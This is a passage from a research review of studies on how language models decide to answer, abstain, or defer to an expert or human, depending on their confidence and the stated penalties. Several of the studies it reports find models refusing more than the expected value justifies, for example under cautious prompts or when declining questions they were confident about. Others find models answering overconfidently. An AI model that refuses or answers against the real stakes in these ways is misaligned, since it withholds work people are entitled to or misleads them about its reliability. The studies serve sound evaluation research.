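The ratio means this only if p and q are on the same scale. You et al. put the log-odds of confidence into their regression and gave each of the 54 conditions its own constant. Those constants absorb the whole effect of the expert's accuracy, so the regression measures only the response to confidence. They examined the response to q separately, by comparing conditions.

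In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) fitted a regression with both predictors to data from 240 people. The participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, and on each trial they could let a simulated AI answer instead. They repeatedly rated their own confidence and the chance that the AI would be right next time. With both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, b₁ was 1.54 (standard error 0.34) and b₂ was 1.92 (standard error 0.32).

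The result is far from b₂ = 0. The coefficients differ by 0.38, with a standard error of about 0.47 if the two estimates are independent, so the data fit b₂ = b₁ well. Biswas and colleagues call belief in the AI the stronger influence, but the coefficients are too close to establish that.

Both influences were weak. Raising confidence by 30 points would lower the chance of deferring from 50% to only about 39%. An experiment would need roughly 300 choices in each of two conditions to detect a difference of that size reliably, compared with a few dozen for the sharper models in the table.

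Equal coefficients also don't show that a model defers at the right point, because the constant can still be wrong. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 36 pairs of histories of a partner's work and tested seven models on them. The best action differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in five. Three models changed or kept their action as expected in every pair, but chose the best action for both histories in only 86% to 97% of pairs. In one scenario, two models correctly chose a more protective contract after the partner failed than after the partner succeeded, but in both cases the contract was more protective than necessary.

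### Stated confidence, believed gain and actual gain

The regression can give different answers depending on whose estimate of p goes into it. There are three candidate predictors of deferral: the confidence a model states, the gain it believes in (the fallback's accuracy as the model understands it, minus the model's estimate of its own), and the actual gain, q − p. Overconfidence separates the last two. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.80 when p is 0.5 and 0.92 when p is 0.8, and that it knows q exactly:

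| p | Confidence | q | Actual gain | Believed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.02 |

If this model defers based on the gain implied by its confidence, it will defer more often at p = 0.8 and q = 0.9 than at p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, although the actual gain is 0.1 in both cases. A regression on actual accuracy would give b₂/b₁ = 2.5, which would suggest that the model gives the fallback too much weight. A regression on the model's confidence would give a ratio of 1. Researchers should run both regressions because the model applies the gain rule correctly to inaccurate confidence, and training it to weigh the fallback differently would not correct that confidence.

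*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found this pattern in a related task, where models decided which contracts to accept. Their decisions were consistent with maximising expected utility given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so the decisions were poor.

Overconfidence by the same amount on every question is harder to detect because it lowers only the constant a and leaves b₁ and b₂ unchanged, just as a general tendency to defer less would. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in self-estimates shifts the effective threshold by the size of the bias. For example, a model that has an escalation threshold of 0.75 but overestimates p by 0.15 escalates only when p is below 0.60.

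Calibration affects which gain the researcher measures. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled GPT-4o's answer probabilities with a temperature of 4.1 to match its accuracy. If the model gives one of four options a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly, rescaling lowers the 0.99 to about 0.57. A gain calculated from 0.57 is an estimate of the actual gain, but the raw 0.99 may be closer to what the model acts on, though this isn't guaranteed.

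The model may also be wrong about q. Biswas and colleagues found that after seeing the AI succeed or fail, people changed their estimate of its accuracy by only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Asking the model directly for its estimate of q reveals such errors. In a separate check by You and colleagues, six of the seven models reported the expert's stated accuracy correctly every time, so misreading is unlikely to explain a weak response to q in those models.

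Stated confidence can also change while the actual gain stays the same. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) stopped reasoning models just before the end of their reasoning and inserted one sentence, either "I feel confident in my answer" or its negation. The problem, the available tool and the earlier reasoning were identical in both cases. Across nine open models and two tasks, the models called the tool more often after the negated sentence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points.

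These changes had little to do with whether the model needed help. In the median experiment, 42% of the changed decisions matched what the model could do unaided, about two percentage points better than changing decisions at random. This is good evidence that expressed confidence can drive deferral independently of the actual gain. It doesn't rule out believed gain as the cause, because the inserted sentence may have lowered the model's estimate of p, which would raise the believed gain by the same amount.

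### What can distort the test

Noise in the estimate of p shrinks b₁ but not b₂, because the researcher sets q exactly. If half the variance in measured confidence is noise, the estimate of b₁ is roughly half its true size. A model that gives the fallback half the weight of its own confidence would then show b₂ = b₁ and appear to defer based on expected accuracy gain. Researchers can reduce this noise by measuring confidence several times, with the question reworded and the options reordered, and using the average. The spread between measurements also shows how much noise remains.

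A single right or wrong answer is an especially noisy proxy for confidence, since a model with p = 0.8 gets one in five such questions wrong. Ackerman used baseline correctness as a proxy for all his models, and also used the entropy of the answer probabilities for some. The strongest partial correlation with delegation was 0.3 for correctness and nearly 0.5 for entropy, though the entropy figure comes from fewer models and questions.

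A model can appear to consult its confidence when it is only deferring on questions that look hard. Ackerman controlled for topic, question length, the share of non-alphabetic characters and, where possible, the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Of the cues that significantly predicted delegation, nearly 30% did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Such controls cover only the cues a researcher thinks of. The controls matter much more for b₁ than for b₂, because a question looks equally hard whichever fallback the prompt describes.

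The response format can also inflate b₁. In many experiments, deferral is a fifth option beside four answers, and the model's choice is the option with the highest probability. Suppose deferral has a probability of 0.30. If the four answers have probabilities of 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the model defers. If they have 0.55, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, it answers, even though the probability of deferral is still 0.30. Low confidence can therefore lead to deferral even when it doesn't raise the probability of deferral. Ackerman addressed this by asking for the decision first, with only "answer" and "delegate" as options, and requesting an answer afterwards. The link between deferral and confidence was weaker in this version but generally remained.

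Prompts that urge caution raise deferral at every level of confidence. In the second phase of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. A refusal could therefore reflect doubt about the options rather than low confidence in the model's own ability to answer. In an experiment by You and colleagues, even the seemingly harmless statement that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, increased asking in five of seven models, by up to 23 percentage points. Researchers should use neutral wording, keep it identical across conditions, and repeat the experiment with other wordings to check whether b₂/b₁ stays about the same.

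The constant a captures a general reluctance to defer, which does no harm as long as the model still defers fairly often. But some of the models Ackerman tested hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. If a model defers on 1% of questions in every condition, we learn almost nothing from equal rates in the two conditions with the same gain. In their main experiment, You et al. included a model only if it asked for help between 5% and 95% of the time when the expert was free and 80% accurate, so their findings don't cover models that almost never or almost always ask. A small reward for deferring could bring a reluctant model into a usable range without excluding it.

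A researcher can tell reluctance from overconfidence by stating the model's accuracy in the prompt, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. If the models accepted the stated figures, different beliefs about their own accuracy can't explain that gap.

Finally, confidence measured after the choice may be a result of that choice. Ackerman let Claude Opus 4.1 explain some of its decisions. The model put its score on the earlier questions at 22% in an explanation for delegating and at 64% in explanations for answering, although the prompt did not include the score. A regression on those figures would show a strong effect of confidence even if confidence had played no part in the decision.

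An experiment can avoid this problem by measuring confidence first, in a separate prompt with no option to defer, as both Kumaran and colleagues and You and colleagues did. Biswas and colleagues used ratings that people gave before each trial, but those ratings were about the task in general rather than the upcoming question. One drawback of measuring confidence early is that the model's answer may have changed by the time it decides whether to defer. Ackerman's models changed their earlier answer on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer. Repeating the analysis without the questions with changed answers, as he did, checks whether the result depends on them.

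## Whether language models abstain according to their confidence

A language model can compare its own accuracy with a fallback's only if it uses some estimate of its own accuracy. Abstention tests this more simply than deferral does, because the model doesn't have to consider a fallback's accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues ran such a test in four phases. In the first, the models had to answer every question, and in the second, they could abstain. In the third, the researchers altered one model's internal state to see whether this changed how often it abstained. In the fourth, they told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given level.

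### From forced answers to free abstention

The 1,000 questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A language model wrote three wrong options for each. In the forced phase, the tested models chose among the four options, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its choice. They then used 1,000 other questions to rescale these probabilities and bring them closer to actual accuracy. "Confidence" below means this rescaled probability unless the text specifies verbal confidence.

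In the next phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain:

| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |

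The accuracies on answered questions are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's text gives 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen, which don't match those shares. Every model was more accurate on the questions it answered, but the improvement was small relative to the number of questions it declined. GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, and its accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

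The indifference point is the confidence at which a fitted curve gives a 50% chance of abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues estimated it at 77% for GPT-4o, so the model usually abstained unless its confidence was high. This estimate depends on which other variables the regression includes. The coefficients they publish for a regression on confidence alone give an indifference point of about 56%.

To check that confidence was not standing in for something else, the researchers added three kinds of rival predictor:

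- a difficulty score, which was the share of 20 repeated runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, with the options in a different order each time
- a retrieval score, which measured how closely text from Wikipedia matched the question
- ten numbers summarising the question's embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning and style

For GPT-4o, the standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, so a rise of one standard deviation in confidence divided the odds of abstaining by about 2.7. This was roughly ten times the effect of difficulty, retrieval or the strongest embedding component.

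GPT-4o's average accuracy over 20 runs is close to p(x), its real chance of being right. The weak effect of difficulty therefore means that GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence on that occasion much more closely than its actual accuracy. We would expect this of a model that acts on its own estimate.

Confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. A regression on confidence alone fit 10.6% better than one with no predictors (a pseudo-R² of 0.106), and including all the predictors raised this to only 13.9%. The fitted curve was also gradual, so GPT-4o would still answer about a quarter of the time when its confidence was 20 points below its indifference point.

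### Changing the model's internal state

These results are correlational. An unfamiliar name in a question, for example, could lower confidence and separately make the model more likely to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues therefore intervened with activation steering. This method requires access to a model's internals, so they used the open model Gemma 3 27B.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Steering changes these numbers while the model is working:

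1. The researchers picked 25 questions on which Gemma gave its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and 25 on which the two were close. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly.
2. They averaged the activations for each group at the last token before the answer and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that leads from low confidence to high confidence.
3. On 500 other questions, they added a small multiple of this direction to the activations to raise confidence, or subtracted it to lower confidence.

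Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. At the strongest setting, steering towards high confidence cut this to 7.0%, and steering towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%. The questions were the same each time, so differences between questions can't explain the change.

The researchers then used mediation analysis to study how steering had this effect. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks and also lowers blood pressure. A mediation analysis estimates how much the drug lowers blood pressure and how much lower blood pressure reduces heart attacks, then multiplies the two to find how much of the benefit comes through blood pressure. Steering could have moved probability from the abstain option to the answers, or changed how often Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the effect to the shift in probability and 26.2%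 to the change in how often Gemma abstained at a given confidence. With question difficulty held constant, the share for the shift in probability was 71.0%.

The direct effect remaining after accounting for both routes was another 39% of the total, so the three percentages add up to 132%. The paper notes that such effects need not sum exactly in a logistic model.

A more serious problem is that the measured shift in probability includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than its best answer. The mediation analysis measured the change in the gap between these two probabilities. Any steering that changed whether Gemma abstained had to change this gap, so finding that it did doesn't show whether confidence or some other reason for caution moved the probabilities.

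The steering direction has a similar weakness. It could include a general inclination to abstain, because the two groups of questions differed in the average probability of both the best answer (64% against 29%) and abstaining (12% against 27%). The researchers deliberately took the direction from the abstention phase, because steering directions usually come from the setting in which they will be used. A direction from the forced phase, where abstaining was impossible, would have been a cleaner test of confidence. The steering results still show that an internal state that normally varies with confidence can control abstention.

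### Instructed thresholds

In the last phase, the prompt told each model to privately estimate the probability that its answer was correct, to answer if this exceeded a threshold T, and otherwise to choose option 5, which now meant seeking advice from an all-knowing model. The researchers varied T from 0% to 100%.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence when forced to answer still predicted which questions it declined. The standardised effects were 1.09 for confidence and 1.03 for the threshold, compared with 0.22 for retrieval, 0.11 for the strongest embedding component and 0.05 for difficulty.

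The models did not apply the threshold exactly. If they had, one extra point of confidence would have offset one extra point of threshold. In the fitted regressions, an extra point of confidence offset 1.80 points of threshold for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. GPT-4o was also too cautious overall. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. By the same regression, at 50% confidence it would abstain slightly more often than not even with a threshold of 0%, at which it should answer every question.

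DeepSeek answered too readily on questions of average difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues' coefficients imply that, at 80% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 96%. They describe DeepSeek as close to ideal because they calculated this indifference point as about 76%, but they did so with the difficulty score set to zero, which describes a question that GPT-4o never gets right.

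With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Selecting a prompt this way helps show that Gemma can follow a threshold, but not that it would do so under an arbitrary wording. The phase as a whole has a similar limit, since a model that applies a threshold when told to might use a different rule without that instruction.

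### Why verbal confidence also predicts abstention

After the forced phase, each model also gave a verbal confidence rating. It saw the question and its earlier answer, then rated the answer on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The last two columns below show how much each kind of confidence improved the prediction of free abstention when added to a regression that already contained the other kind and the rival predictors.

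| Model | AUROC, verbal | AUROC, token-probability | Added by verbal (pseudo-R²) | Added by token-probability (pseudo-R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

The AUROC values here are for the 1,000 test questions. The paper's main text gives a much higher AUROC, 0.90, for GPT-4o's token-probability confidence and doesn't explain the difference.

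Verbal confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, yet it helped to predict abstention in all four models. This can happen if the same mistaken estimate of accuracy affects both the confidence rating and the choice to abstain. Suppose a model underestimates its accuracy on questions about obscure prizes, which it answers as accurately as any others. It will give those answers low ratings and also abstain on them often. The ratings will then predict abstention without predicting accuracy.

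Kumaran and colleagues suggest instead that verbal confidence reflects a separate self-evaluation, which the model uses alongside the strength of its preferred answer. Their controls for question content count against the simplest version of the obscure-prize explanation. But the ten numbers they used to summarize each question's embedding captured only 23% of the variation, so the model may still abstain more on some kinds of question because of their content.

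Gemma's activations suggest that its abstention depends on more than token-probability and verbal confidence. A linear readout of the activations just before Gemma's forced answer explained 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence. Those activations also predicted later abstention with both measures held constant, with an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers could not identify the extra information, but it does not seem to be hidden knowledge of which answers were right, because a signal trained to predict correctness did not improve the prediction of abstention once they had accounted for both measures.

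### What the prompts contributed

The cautious prompt in the free-abstention phase told the models to abstain if they saw no clearly correct answer, which is close to telling them to abstain when their confidence is low. The phase is therefore weak evidence that the models would follow such a rule without being told to.

The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis after it abstained on only 4% of the questions. This is understandable, since about 40 abstentions would have given imprecise estimates. But the finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model applies only to models that abstained fairly often under this prompt.

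The response format is another concern, because abstaining was a fifth option and could lose to one strong answer even if its own probability hadn't changed. This is partly addressed by a supplementary analysis of the threshold phase, in which the probability GPT-4o gave to abstaining fell by about 8 percentage points for every 20-point rise in its confidence. The effect therefore didn't depend only on which option was most probable.

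Together, the phases are good evidence that confidence drives abstention in these models under these prompts. They can't show that confidence matters more than expected accuracy gain, because no phase included a fallback whose accuracy varied. The models also answered without writing out their reasoning, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether reasoning models behave the same way.

### Medical questions with a fact missing

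In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found far less abstention with a different prompt. They tested models on medical multiple-choice questions, with and without an option to abstain. In some versions of the questions, they had GPT-4.1-mini remove the fact most important for reaching the correct answer. In the prompt, they told the models that one option was correct and asked them to do their best to select it.

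The table shows results for some of the open models, tested without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning on AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. The accuracies come from versions with no option to abstain.

| Model | Accuracy, full question | Accuracy, fact removed | Abstained, full question | Abstained, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 55.0% | 44.6% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.7% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
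| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.9% | 43.4% | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.4% | 35.9% | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.7% | 20.4% | 36.6% | 36.0% |

The two most accurate models in the table, phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B, rarely abstained, even when a key fact was removed from the question. phi-4 would have been wrong on more than half of the altered questions, but it declined fewer than 4% of them. The researchers also measured uncertainty by how many answer options they had to include to capture the right one 90% of the time, which averaged nearly four for phi-4. The smallest Qwen model abstained much more often, but at the same rate whether or not the key fact was present.

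Both studies tested Gemma 3 27B, and its accuracy was about 55% in each. It abstained on 27.2% of the SimpleQA questions under a prompt that emphasized safety, and on 0.4% of the full medical questions when asked for its best effort. The questions also differed, so the prompt wording may not explain the whole gap. But such a large gap at similar accuracy suggests that a model's abstention rate reveals little about its confidence unless we also know the prompt. The medical results are compatible with a model that follows its confidence but abstains only when that confidence is very low.

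Annotators reviewed 49 altered questions given to Qwen models and judged abstention appropriate on 38. The models abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11. Five of the seven abstentions, or 71%, were therefore appropriate, and Machcha and colleagues conclude from this that the models rarely abstained unnecessarily. However, abstaining at random would have been appropriate 78% of the time. The sample is too small to show that the models did worse than chance, but it provides no evidence that they recognised when to abstain.

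Two of the paper's other results should be read with caution. Its AMBOSS tables show zero abstention for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in every condition, including those without an option to abstain. The tables leave the rate blank for other models in those conditions, so the zeros may not be real measurements. Machcha and colleagues also conclude that offering an abstain option makes models more uncertain, because more options are then needed to capture the right answer. Part of that increase comes from having one more option to include. For GPT-4o-mini with step-by-step prompts, the average number of options needed rose by exactly one, from 5.71 to 6.71.

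### The model's own knowledge or shared difficulty

A model may have low confidence on a question because it lacks knowledge that a human expert might have, or because the question is hard for everybody. The reason determines whether the questions it declines are good ones to give to someone else.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned ten open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would assign to the correct option. Before training, the models' verbal estimates had almost no correlation with this probability (r = 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers read the trained estimates from the models' activations instead of asking for a written number.

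The trained estimates often followed the model's consistency rather than its accuracy. Consistency is how strongly the model's probability concentrates on one option, whether or not that option is correct. Yax and colleagues define it as 1 − H / log M, where H is the entropy of the option probabilities and M is the number of options. It ranges from 0, when all options are equally probable, to 1, when one option has all the probability.

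Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.03 each. Its accuracy on the question is 0.91 if the likeliest option is right and 0.03 if it is wrong. Its consistency is 0.71 either way, so an estimate based on consistency would be the same in both cases.

On medical topics left out of its training, one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, gave estimates that correlated more strongly with its consistency (r = 0.94) than with its accuracy (r = 0.81). The estimates were much too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the held-out topics were closer to the training data, they followed accuracy almost perfectly (r = 0.99). Across the models, estimates began to follow consistency early in training and continued to do so on new subjects. They began to follow accuracy later, and only on questions like those in the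 training data.

Deferring could often help most when the model is confidently wrong. If the model's favourite option in the example question is wrong, and an expert would answer correctly 90% of the time, deferring would raise the chance of a correct answer by 87 percentage points, but a rule based on confidence would probably let the model answer.

However, consistency is a property of one model's answers, so abstentions that follow it may not follow difficulty that others share. Measuring shared difficulty requires another party's accuracy on the same questions. Kumaran and colleagues' data allow a partial test, because the study also used GPT-4o's difficulty score for the other models. In the free phase, at equal confidence, the odds that Gemma would abstain were about 2.3 times as high on a question GPT-4o never got right as on one it always got right. Gemma's abstentions therefore partly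 followed difficulty it shared with GPT-4o. The effect was not statistically significant for DeepSeek or Qwen in that phase.

If Gemma handed its declined questions to GPT-4o, this shared difficulty would reduce the benefit but probably not eliminate it. Kumaran and colleagues also measured Gemma's average accuracy on each question over 20 runs, and it had a correlation of 0.44 with GPT-4o's accuracy. Given the spread of the two scores, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by about half a point for each one-point rise in Gemma's. Because this is less than one point, the expected gain from deferral was, on average, largest on the questions where Gemma was least accurate, as the confidence rule requires. But a correlation of 0.44 leaves many exceptions, and with an AUROC of 0.63, Gemma's confidence would only roughly identify the questions it answers least accurately. A human expert's accuracy could rise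 more or less steeply with Gemma's, and measuring this would require human answers to the same questions.

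## Whether language models adjust to the cost of errors and of asking

Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence helps determine which questions it declines. A model should also answer fewer questions when the penalty for mistakes rises, and ask for help less often when the penalty for asking rises. Experiments can test this by varying the penalties stated in the prompt and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

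### Two thresholds

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining earns nothing. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns it p − (1 − p) · L points on average, which is positive when p is above L/(1 + L). For L = 3, this threshold is 0.75. At p = 0.80, answering earns 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 points on average, and at p = 0.70 it loses 0.20.

This is Chow's rule in other units. Declining scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + L less. The loss from declining, as a fraction of the loss from a wrong answer, is therefore c = 1/(1 + L), and Chow's threshold of 1 − c equals L/(1 + L). Researchers can also build the threshold into the scores. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ, so answering has an expected score of p − τ and is worthwhile whenever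 p is above τ.

If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an error, while escalating to a human costs the human's time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that the model should escalate when p is below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. If a review costs €5 and an error costs €20, the threshold is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. At p = 0.70, acting costs €6 on average, so the model should escalate because the review costs less.

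That formula assumes the human is always right. In the general version, from Shaikh's *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), the threshold is the human's accuracy, q, minus the ratio of escalation cost to error cost. The model therefore defers when the expected accuracy gain is worth more than the fee. If the model can defer partway through an answer, the cost of finishing also matters. In this example, another €1 of computing would raise the threshold by five percentage points, before allowing for what the model might learn by continuing.

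### Penalties from 0.1 to 100 points

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. Over that range, the confidence above which a model should answer rises from 9% to 99%. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is very hard even for experts, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), and GSM8K (school arithmetic).

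Abstention barely changed as the penalty rose. Verbal confidence also stayed about the same, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right. Confidence ranked the answers about as well at high penalties as at low ones, so a worse confidence signal doesn't explain why the models failed to adjust.

The researchers then replaced each model's decisions with the rule of answering only when verbal confidence was at least L/(1 + L). The table shows results for six of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + L, and declining every question would score 0.

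| Model | Mean verbal confidence | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold rule | Expected loss by its own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0.084 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0.368 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 | 0.059 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 | 0.174 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 | 0.025 |

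The rule improved every score, but all ten models would have scored higher by declining every question. The improvement therefore shows that the models should have abstained far more often, not that their verbal confidence reliably indicated which questions to answer. On HLE, their calibration errors ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points.

The last column gives the loss that a model's decisions would cause if its verbal confidence were accurate, which helps separate overconfidence from a failure to apply the threshold. For Qwen3-Next this loss is 0.025, compared with the 0.421 that the rule actually saved. Most of its answers looked nearly reasonable given its stated confidence, but that confidence was much too high. GPT-5-nano much more clearly failed to act on its confidence, since it stated 51% on average and often answered even though the threshold was above 90%.

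GPQA Diamond is a fairer test because some models were reasonably calibrated on it. GPT-5-mini had a calibration error of 9 points there, and the rule raised its score across all penalties from 0.252 to 0.320. On GSM8K there was little to gain because the models made few mistakes. The rule slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score, from 0.434 to 0.425, because the model was right about 97% of the time but its reported confidence averaged only 81%.

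Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models "almost never abstain" under high penalties doesn't seem to hold for GPT-5-mini. Its confidence and calibration error imply that about 9% of its answers on HLE were right, so answering everything would have scored −0.82 at best. Its actual score of −0.537 implies that about a third or more of its replies contained no answer. This calculation doesn't contradict their separate finding that the abstention rate didn't change with the penalty.

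The prompt may also have discouraged abstention, since it included the instruction "provide your best answer". A second version kept that instruction and added another to use confidence when deciding whether to abstain, but the models' behavior hardly changed. A version without the request for a best answer would have been a useful comparison.

### The same odds with and without a question

The models might be unable to work out the expected value of answering, or they might be able to but not do it. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, submitted to ICLR 2026, by comparing four-option science questions from GPQA with a simple gamble. In the gamble, one of four boxes held a prize, giving a 25% chance of choosing correctly. The table shows how often three models from 2024 refused to answer or to open a box.

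| Points if right / wrong | Threshold | GPT-4o, questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro, questions | All three, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | 100% | 7% | 42% | 6% | 93–99% |
| 1 / −8 | 89% | 6% | 22% | 5% | 97–100% |
| 1 / −4 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 4% | 98–100% |
| 4 / −1 | 20% | 4% | 6% | 5% | 2–8% |
| 8 / −1 | 11% | 3% | 6% | 3% | 0–5% |
| 1 / 0 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

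The models almost always made the right choice with the boxes, but with the questions, their refusals rose far too little as the penalty grew. Judging by their scores, the three models were right on 52% to 57% of the questions when they had to answer them all, so even a model that could identify its own mistakes perfectly would have refused more than 40% at a penalty of 8 points. In the top row, an answer could never earn anything, yet GPT-4o still answered 93% of the questions.

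Wu and colleagues read 100 of the models' outputs for each task. The models calculated an expected value in 95 of the outputs about boxes but in only four of those about questions. In one of the other 96 outputs about questions, a model reported 95% confidence but refused to answer because the 8-point penalty seemed too large. Answering had an expected value of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points. Models that skip the calculation can therefore be too cautious on a particular question even if they answer too many overall.

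Models did better when the task was split into three separate prompts. The model first answered the question, then gave its confidence, and finally received the answer, the confidence and the scoring rule and decided whether to submit. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, separate prompts raised the average score of six models on GPQA from −3.47 to −1.31. Putting all three steps in a single prompt left the average almost unchanged at −3.43. Separate prompts also raised the scores of two reasoning models, o3-mini from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23.

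All of these GPQA scores are still below 0, the score for refusing every question. On MMLU, an easier set of questions covering many subjects, the average rose from −0.36 to 0.01. When guessing was worthwhile, with 4 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, separate prompts lowered the average on GPQA from 0.34 to 0.30 because the models refused questions when they should have guessed.

With separate prompts, GPT-4o scored −0.05 when the penalty for a mistake was 8 points but −1.12 when it was only 4. A plausible explanation is that its confidence estimates were coarse. If it often reported a confidence such as 85%, it would fall below the 89% threshold for the larger penalty but above the 80% threshold for the smaller one. It would then refuse most questions in the first setting and answer them in the second, even if it followed the rule exactly.

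### More abstention without a moving threshold

A model can abstain often without responding to the confidence threshold set for answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that scoring models only on accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing. They propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, with t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this rule, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining when p, the probability of being right, is above t.

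Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposal on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One set of prompts stated only the scoring rule, and another also told the model to reply with just its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 factual questions.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
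| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention by 71 points. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly lowered abstention both with and without the line. With the line, abstention had little room to rise above 93%, but this can't explain the drop without it. Four other models in the study had more room to rise, abstaining on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, but their rates rose by at most 3.4 points over the same range of t.

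Moon also looked for decisions that no fixed estimate of accuracy could justify. If a model declines a question at t = 0.5 because it thinks p is below 0.5, it should also decline at t = 0.9. Without the extra line, one model broke this pattern on 40% of questions, and the average was 13.5%. Some of these reversals may not be mistakes in applying the rule, because the threshold in the prompt might have changed the model's estimate of p.

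In another test, the models did not have to estimate p. The prompt showed each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to submit it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. When the prompt gave the same probabilities without the question or the answer, the average was 0.18. As with Wu and colleagues' boxes, the models responded more to the odds when there was no question.

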